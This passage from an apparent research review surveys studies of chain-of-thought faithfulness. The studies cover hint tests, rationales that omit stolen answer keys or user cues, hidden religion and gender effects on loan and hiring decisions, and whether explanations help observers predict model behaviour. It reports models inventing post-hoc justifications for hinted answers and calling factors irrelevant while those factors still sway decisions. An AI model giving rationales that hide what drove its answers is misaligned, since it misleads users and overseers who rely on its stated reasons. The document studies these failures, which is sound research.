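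The search also missed some acknowledgments. In one final answer, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash chose D "as indicated by the provided answer key". The search for the stolen key looked only for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", so it counted this answer as not mentioning the key. Young objects that the answer disguises how the key was obtained. It does, but a reader would still learn that the model relied on a key.

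The cases that Young read individually provide better evidence. One question was about urinary catheters in patients with diabetes, and the hint pointed to the false claim that mineral crusts are less likely to form on these patients' catheters. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. But its final answer was the hinted option, on the grounds that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so leaves fewer minerals to form a crust. This argument did not appear in the thinking text. A user who saw only the final answer would have read a plausible medical explanation that the model wrote after settling on the hinted option. Young found answers like this among more than 60 that he examined, but does not estimate how common they are.

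### Is an omission unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not by itself make a rationale unfaithful. A few sentences can report only some of the computations behind an answer, so an omission may make a rationale incomplete without making its statements false. They also point out that a rationale can mention a hint that did not affect the answer.

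In the example of 91, a hint test can't distinguish an incomplete rationale from an inaccurate one. After reading the professor's opinion, the model writes "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime". It may have checked those three numbers and stopped before 7 because of the professor's opinion. The rationale would then describe real steps but omit the reason for stopping. Or the model may have adopted the professor's answer at once and listed the three numbers to support it, in which case the rationale would misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

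Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result, that most rationales omit the hint that changed the answer. They gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a hint, which was a professor's opinion, a data tag containing an answer, or black squares beside the suggested option. For almost every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80 percent of the rationales for switched answers omitted the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then tested these rationales for faithfulness in other ways.

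#### Filler and unlearning

The filler test replaced each rationale with three dots while leaving the hint in place, and many answers changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares, 58 of 95 answers on easy science questions no longer matched the hinted option. The results varied greatly, however. Google's Gemma-3-4B changed 45 percent of its answers on those questions after the professor's hint, but none of 83 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, replacing the rationale changed only 1 of 659 answers when the hint was the data tag.

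Unlearning, Tutek and colleagues' method of training a model to assign a low probability to a sentence of its rationale, produced higher figures for the Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B with the professor's hint, it changed the answer in 47 of 56 usable cases on StrategyQA, but for Gemma it changed none of 83. Some of the remaining results rest on very few cases, because Llama-3-8B often wrote an empty rationale when given a hint.

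Zaman and Srivastava count these rationales as faithful by the other two tests. But a rationale whose bad arguments lead the model to the professor's option would easily pass the filler test. The results therefore show that rationales that don't mention the hint sometimes affect the answer, but not that they describe how the hint worked.

#### Asking again

If a rationale omits the hint only because it is a short and selective account, another attempt might include it. To measure this, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 responses to each question. They defined a score called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k rationales mentions the hint:

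faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that chose the hinted option, c is the number of those whose rationales mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly drawn rationales all omit the hint. If 10 of 100 rationales mention the hint, a single drawn rationale has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it, and a set of 16 has an 84 percent chance of including at least one that mentions it.

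With the professor's hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the data tag or the black squares, the average scores of all three models barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steep rise is evidence of incompleteness and the flat scores of genuine unfaithfulness. They say the score should grow similarly for every hint if models were faithful at random.

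That last step does not hold, because the models' rationales mentioned some hints far more often than others to begin with. In the single-response experiment, 17 to 20 percent of Gemma's rationales for switched answers mentioned the professor, and less than 1 percent mentioned the data tag. If each attempt has an independent 18 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts will include at least one mention about 96 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if the chance is 0.5 percent. Chance alone would produce one steep line and one nearly flat one, so their shapes don't show whether an account is incomplete or unfaithful.

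Someone who asks Gemma the same question many times will probably learn about the professor, but rarely about the data tag or the black squares. Repetition therefore does little to reveal the influences that a reader is least likely to notice. One exception is Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, which mentioned all three kinds of hint more often with repetition, although the gains were smaller for the tag and the squares.

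Errors by the judge may also have inflated the scores. Zaman and Srivastava used a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to detect mentions and compared its labels with their own on 100 rationales. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 percent of the real ones. It wrongly reported a mention in 11 percent of the rationales that had none. If such errors were independent, the judge would report at least one false mention 85 percent of the time when given 16 rationales that all omitted the hint. The flat lines for the tag and the squares suggest that the judge made few such errors with those hints, but its errors could account for part of the rise with the professor's hint.

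#### Tracing the hint's effect

Zaman and Srivastava's most direct evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. The intermediate step here is a rationale that doesn't mention the hint. Let x be the question and c the rationale the model writes for it, let x_h and c_h be the question and rationale when the hint is present, and let p_h be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

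- direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)
- indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

In the 91 example, the direct effect is how much more probable "yes" becomes when the professor's opinion is added to the question but the model keeps its original rationale, which includes the factor 7. The indirect effect is how much more probable it becomes when the opinion is left out but the model is given the rationale that stops at 5.

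With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The direct effect was generally larger with the data tag, which states the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Qwen-3-32B behaved differently with the tag. The rationales it wrote after seeing the tag made the hinted option less probable, so the tag must have worked in some other way. A direct effect like this is close to what Jia and colleagues count as incompleteness.

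An indirect effect shows that the rationale helped carry the hint's influence, but not that a reader could tell the hint had influenced the answer. Any text that argues for "yes" is likely to make "yes" more probable, whatever caused the model to write it. In some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the rationale influenced the answer but gave invented reasons instead of mentioning the hint. In one, the model defended the hinted option by treating an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be free of obstacles. In others, it added false statements.

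The objection shows only that the score is misnamed. A hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and a rationale that fails it may still describe other parts of the process correctly. But the omitted hint matters, because the researchers selected cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared. That makes the hint one of the causally important factors that Barez and colleagues say a faithful chain of thought should identify. Even a short rationale should mention it, especially when doing so would take only a few words.

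### Influences that nobody planted

Hints about professors and stolen answer keys are artificial, and models might respond to them differently than to influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer should be "yes". The 4,834 pairs covered topics such as the locations of places, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Fifteen models, plus one with no training as an assistant, each answered every question ten times.

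Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It explained that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered "no" again, this time explaining that places on different continents cannot meaningfully be south of one another. Either rationale might convince a reader who saw it alone. Together they suggest that a tendency to answer "no" to questions of this form influenced the model, and neither rationale mentions that tendency.

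The researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning. They flagged 13.5 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking text. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet think for longer raised its rate slightly, because it sometimes made up reasons for an answer where it had often declined to answer for lack of information.

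Some apparent contradictions arose because the questions were ambiguous. An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 percent, and stricter removal of ambiguous questions lowered them to between 0.04 and 13.5 percent. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the remaining questions are still ambiguous. The remaining ambiguity cannot explain the rate for GPT-4o-mini, but it could explain most or all of the flagged pairs for the best models.

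Another possible explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls a different release date for the same film under each wording, it may report each date faithfully. In a typical model, the facts changed but the argument did not in about half of the flagged pairs, so this explanation may apply to them. In another 18 percent, the model used the same facts but a different argument, as Gemini did about the river, which faulty recall cannot explain.

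These influences may matter more when a model makes decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for factors that changed decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions but that the rationales rarely gave as reasons. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers compared seven models' decisions on the two versions and checked the rationales wherever the decision changed.

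In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both rationales discussed the applicant's debts relative to income, which were too serious to overlook in the first and outweighed by good credit in the second. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, usually without citing gender, and most effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

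The average effects are more reliable than the figure of 12.4 percent. Each version of an application received only one response, and a borderline application might get a different decision if resubmitted unchanged. Some of the changed decisions therefore probably had nothing to do with religion, so there was no reason for their rationales to cite it. An average difference of 3.7 points over thousands of pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

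Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish between repeating a fact from the application and citing it as a reason, and only count the second as disclosure. But they also count it as disclosure when a rationale names a factor and dismisses it. This affects how to interpret the result for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which the study describes as the most transparent of the seven models. Grok's rationales mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. On loan applications, its rationales described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the details affected the decision anyway, that statement is false, and it could mislead a loan officer more than leaving them out would.

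## Does a rationale help predict what the model will do next?

A rationale also leads readers to expect certain answers in new cases. A loan officer who reads that a model rejected an application because of the applicant's debts will expect it to approve a similar applicant without debts. If the model rejects that applicant too, the rationale has misled the officer. Researchers can check such expectations by giving the model the second case, without planting an influence in the question as a hint test requires.

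### How the test works

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read a model's rationale can predict that model's answers to related questions. The observer can be a person or another language model. In the usual test, the observer sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. The observer then reads the model's rationale for its original answer and predicts again. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's actual answer, even when that answer is wrong.

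Suppose a model answers that 91 is not prime, and the changed question asks about 61, which is prime. An observer who has seen only the answer would probably expect the model to get 61 right. An observer who also sees and trusts the rationale "Numbers ending in 1 are never prime" would expect the model to get 61 wrong, and will be correct if the model does apply that rule. An unsound rationale can therefore be very useful for predicting the model's answers. The sound rationale "7 × 13 = 91" is much less useful for this, because it concerns only 91.

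A rise in accuracy means more when there was little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the rise by the largest rise possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.79, the rise is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means every prediction was correct with the rationale, 0 means the rationale left accuracy unchanged, and a negative gain means the rationale lowered it. The measure becomes unstable when observers already predict well without the rationale. Going from 0.96 to 0.97 is a normalized gain of 0.25, which a few lucky guesses could produce.

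Mayne and colleagues test whether a rationale is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But a rationale can do this without describing the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model might recall which small numbers are prime but give a rationale that describes testing them for divisors. An observer who believes the rationale will still predict the model's answers about small numbers correctly.

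A faithful rationale can also give an observer very little help in predicting the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the rationale doesn't mention because it was irrelevant to the original question.

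### Predictions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven data sets contained short descriptions of people, from which the models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. For most of the changed questions, the researchers used other real entries from the same data that differed in one or two features, such as a patient's age. This avoided the medically impossible patients that automatic rewriting can produce. Five models served as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions.

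Explanations from all 18 models improved observers' predictions. Observers were right 64 to 75 percent of the time without an explanation and 70 to 82 percent of the time with one, depending on the model they were predicting. The normalized gain ranged from 11 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, to 37 percent for Gemma-3-4B. Models larger than Gemma-3-4B had no consistent advantage. The gain was 35 percent for GPT-5.2 and 28 percent for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

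No explanation could have produced a perfect score, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of 78 percent. The actual gain was 36 percent, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The normalized gain also differed widely between tasks. It was 43 percent on the diabetes questions and 6 percent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, even though continuing straight was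 still the choice that fit its principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but in both versions the choice spared the women and the stated principle did not mention gender.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. About 15 percent of Qwen3-0.6B's explanations met this definition, compared with 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The name is somewhat too strong, because the definition also covers explanations that fail to correct a mistake the observers would have made anyway.

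Part of the benefit may also not depend on what the explanation says, since almost any argument for the original answer might persuade an observer that the model will stick to it. Without an explanation, observers too often expected the model to change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35 percent of the time without an explanation and 18 percent with one. The effect was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate observer, which made this error 17 percent of the time without an explanation and 12 percent with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, a normalized gain of about 23 percent, while the three weakest observers had normalized gains of 33 to 36 percent.

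### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to pick out thousands of cases in which a model did something unexpected, mostly in response to real users' requests. Claude then edited each prompt in various ways to find out what had caused the behaviour, and the researchers sampled 30 responses to every version.

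In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, usually as 2 to 9, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the first number as a maximum.

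Karvonen and colleagues had observers read a conversation and a proposed edit, and judge whether the edit would change the frequency of a model's behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They then asked two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. Those explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Three tools that read a model's activations did not help observers either.

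Qwen3-8B took part in both studies, which makes the contrast easier to interpret:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing between two answers | Responding to open-ended requests |
| Behaviour studied | Ordinary answers | Responses that seemed unexpected |
| Typical change | One or two listed features | An edit anywhere in the prompt |
| What the observer saw first | The question and a bare answer | The whole conversation |
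| Gain from Qwen3-8B's explanations | 29 percent, normalized | None |

The difference therefore can't come from the choice of models alone, although Karvonen and colleagues did run Qwen3-8B without a thinking text. They suggest that the tasks explain the difference. A description of a patient lists perhaps ten features, an explanation of the diagnosis usually says which ones mattered, and the changed question alters one or two of those features. In a long conversation, the cause can be a parameter name or the order of a list, which an explanation is much less likely to mention.

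Selecting for unexpected behaviour probably made this worse. If Gemma had been able to recognise that the names "max" and "min" were misleading, it might not have misread the function. The observers also started with more information, because a conversation contains the model's full response, including any reasons it gave. The bare answers in the study by Mayne and colleagues left much more for an explanation to add.

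Karvonen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking text and found rationales that lead to wrong predictions. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. An observer who believed this would expect the same choice wherever the show appeared in the list. But when the investigator moved it from first place to last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

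### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

An explanation might help an observer because the model has access to information about itself that outsiders lack. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more helpful for all five families:

| Model family | Gain, own explanations | Gain, other models' explanations | Difference in points |
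|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee who had more education and had worked there longer. All five observers correctly predicted the model's answer about the second employee when they read its own explanation of the first case, and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

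Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's own explanations consistently predicted its other answers better than other models' explanations did. But the other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain in prediction, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might give for the answer. The remaining tenth doesn't require a model to observe its own workings. A model that weighs salary heavily when it judges an employee will probably do the same when it later makes up an explanation. Its explanation would then predict its other answers better than an outsider's would, even if it contained no record of how the model reached the first answer.

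Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One copy of each model was trained to predict itself and another to predict the other model, using the same number of examples. If a model had useful private information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but for both models the other's predictions were equally good.

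Earlier results conflict too. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports that Binder and colleagues found a model could predict its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could. Karvonen and colleagues, who tested the same two models as Li and colleagues, report that Binder and colleagues did not find this advantage with planted hints but Li and colleagues did. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in its behaviour, which takes more data when the tasks are varied.

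### Different observers and different questions

All the observers so far were language models, and people may get less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

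The volunteers' notes show how explanations helped and hindered them. Some found a criterion in the explanation and applied it to the new question. One volunteer read that programmes provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Others relied on a persuasive detail that did not determine the answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer changed a correct prediction about police officers to an incorrect one.

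Language models benefited far more in the same study. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one. These observers first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A gain measured with language models is therefore weak evidence that people would gain as much.

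How much an explanation helps also depends on how researchers change the question. Hong and Roth compared seven methods. When they added background facts to a question, explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 76 to 82 percent. When GPT-3.5 wrote the new question, accuracy fell from 56 to 54 percent with explanations. Replacing a word like "all" with "some" left little room for improvement, because the volunteers were already right 82 percent of the time. Questions that contradicted an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, were so hard that the volunteers did worse than chance even with an explanation.

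*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared how much different types of explanation help predict a model's answers. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Chains of thought raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, but post-hoc rationales raised it by only 3 to 4.5. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer, measured by altering the passage, raised it by 10 to 17 points. Naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

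These results do not establish that a chain of thought is generally more predictive. In their January study, Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two types of rationale. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations averaging 135 words were more helpful than thinking texts averaging 722.

The choice of questions can explain much of the June result. Two questions about one passage often depend on the same facts, and a longer rationale is more likely to include them. In one example, the changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The rationale had already noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which nearly answers the changed question. Hong and Roth also gave the observer one model's chain of thought to help it predict another model. Llama's chain of thought raised the observer's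 accuracy by 24 points when predicting Llama and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of its benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task that helped predict any of the models.

### Training models to give predictive explanations

If researchers can measure how well a rationale predicts behaviour, they can also train models to do better on that measure. Hase and Potts do this in four steps:

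1. The model answers a question and a changed version of it, writing a chain of thought each time.
2. Another model reads the chain of thought for the original question and predicts the answer to the changed one.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model tries up to ten times to rewrite its rationale so that the prediction comes out right.
4. Training makes the predictive rationales more probable and the misleading ones less probable.

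In one version of the method, the original question contains a planted cue, such as the user's opinion, and the changed question omits it. The training rewards rationales that attribute the answer to the cue if and only if the cue affected it. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer recognised 12 percent of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before training. After training, it recognised 87 percent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 percent of the other cases. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points on a score that combines these two rates.

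The training does not make the model resist the cue. One question was whether it was wrong for a wife to eat the last donut after her husband said he would have it for breakfast. The user thought it wasn't. After training, gpt-oss-120b argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. It had also answered no before the training, but without mentioning the user's opinion.

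The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training, and a smaller model trained on exam questions also improved on three other question sets. The improvement did not carry over to cues against an option, such as a label calling it incorrect. The combined score for Qwen3-235B rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues favouring an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. This suggests that the models learned mainly to report one kind of influence rather than influences in general.

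With more varied changes, such as replacing "most" with "least", the method raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, an observer who saw no rationale also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict but its rationales had not become more informative. Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on planted cues and training on these broader changes.

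#### General descriptions of behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models to describe how they handle a whole class of requests, rather than explain a single answer. When asked about requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B said it would not respond to them, but it then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The training method can make the description fit the behaviour, the behaviour fit the description, or both at once.

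The researchers first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. A model learned to generate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads, but the researchers told it the probabilities of only 50. They then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own flips for 40 of the others. On the last 10 coins, which they left out of this training, the R² between the stated and actual probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true probabilities of 90 coins did about equally well on the last 10.

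A panel of language models judged whether a model's responses to requests it might refuse fitted the rule it had described. Training the descriptions raised the normalized gain from −9 to 81 percent on 400 new borderline requests. In another test, Google's Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse by its own description. The model refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent afterward. The panel's scores also improved for two categories of request left out of training. The researchers did not test requests designed to trick the model.

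Training the behaviour instead made the model safer but left its descriptions uninformative, with a normalized gain of −29 percent. On a standard safety test, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 15 to 0.5 percent. The model also refused 10 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent.

A model can satisfy this kind of training with a description too vague to be wrong. Pres and colleagues found that models often converged on the principle "be safe" for every type of request, which may be true but doesn't tell anyone what the model will refuse. To prevent this, they asked the model to state specifically what it would and would not write, and chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule. This worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which refused so few requests that a vague rule scored as well as a precise one.

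#### Confident but wrong explanations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their investigations in two ways. In the first, a model saw its own conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially, including on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. On new investigations, they became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. However, they answered only yes or no, and someone has to think of the right edit first.

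The second way was to train the models to write full explanations, listing causes and the experiments that supported them. This worked much less well. On questions where a user had stated an opinion, the original Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the opinion as a cause of the answer about 1 percent of the time. After training, they cited it in 84 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer and in 82 percent of the cases where it had made almost no difference. The model had mostly learned to cite the opinion every time, so the 84 percent figure alone would make its explanations look much more honest than they were. The larger model learned to distinguish the cases to some extent, with rates of 61 and 31 percent.

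On new investigations, the trained explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The explanations often made confident but wrong claims about specific edits and their effects. A strong observer could already predict well from the conversation alone, so relying on these claims was more likely to make its predictions worse.

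## How often does a right answer come with a wrong rationale?

A rationale can predict a model's answers well and still be a bad argument for them. A model that follows the rule "Numbers ending in 1 are never prime" will correctly say that 91 is not prime, but it will also say this about 61, which is prime. To measure how often right answers come with bad arguments, researchers have to judge the rationale separately from the answer, and the share they report depends heavily on who or what judges it.

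### How researchers score soundness

Expert judgment is the usual standard for deciding whether a rationale is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of these. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and a second judge may well overlook the same error.

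Experts agree less about where an argument goes wrong than about whether it does. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators read 18 solutions to physics problems. Pairs agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step was the first false one.

Language models can grade proofs more cheaply than people can. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3 percent of a test set of 292 proofs. Other judge models grade far too leniently. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them with 48 experts on university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who found the right area but skipped several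 required steps. Experts gave the solution 9 points out of 14, but the judge model, Gemini, called it "completely correct".

A judge model can rank other models accurately and still misgrade individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models and human experts' average scores, but still recommends that humans check individual grades. Judges seem to have particular trouble with weak proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge with no reference solution or marking scheme overrated the worst proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale.

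Yeadon and colleagues found that giving the judge the right answer mostly helps it check the answer. They asked eight models to look for errors in 237 physics solutions. Giving the models the right answer raised their balanced accuracy from 64 to 80 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of error-free ones they passed. The models caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers, but no more, and possibly fewer, in solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

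The researchers then told seven of the judges that wrong answers were correct. When the supposedly correct answer matched that of a flawed solution, the judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the flawed solutions than when given the true answer. When it contradicted an error-free solution, they flagged 58 points more of these solutions. In 83 percent of the newly flagged solutions, they marked a particular step as wrong, although the reference labels listed no error there. The answer a judge is given evidently affects how it assesses the reasoning, which makes it a poor detector of right answers with wrong rationales.

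Models also don't always assess their own work accurately. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason and then assess what they had written. Some models recognised the flaw much more reliably than others.

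Scoring each step separately can expose errors in a rationale that reaches the right answer. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) includes a medical calculation in which a model reached the correct value despite inventing several intermediate claims. But scoring steps separately can miss gaps between them. For example, a grader who checks one sentence at a time may give full marks to "91 is odd. 91 is not divisible by 5. So 91 is not prime," because all three sentences are true. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two sentences, though, since the same reasoning would show that 97, which is prime, is not prime.

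A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a formal language, would reject that argument. But it cannot check whether the formal statement is the one someone meant to prove. According to *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), a few participants mistranslated a problem into formal language and then correctly proved their version. Another had to find all solutions of an equation and proved that every solution has a certain form, but not that every number of that form is a solution.

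### High rates in small models

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) reports that Llama-2 7B answered 59 percent of StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged only 19 percent of the rationales for those correct answers valid. On 100 rationales, GPT-4's labels agreed with the researchers' own with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

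Guessing explains much of this result. A model that knew 18 percent of the answers and flipped a coin for the rest would also score 59 percent, and about 70 percent of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The 19 percent therefore reflects Llama-2's low accuracy on these questions as much as the quality of its rationales.

Kawabata and Sugawara were mainly interested in verifiers, models that choose the best of several solutions. Developers usually train a verifier to prefer solutions with right answers, whatever the rationale. The researchers gave verifiers sets of five solutions: one with a valid rationale, two with right answers but invalid rationales, and two with wrong answers. Adding more valid rationales to the training data made verifiers better at choosing the solution with the valid rationale, but hardly changed how often they chose a right answer.

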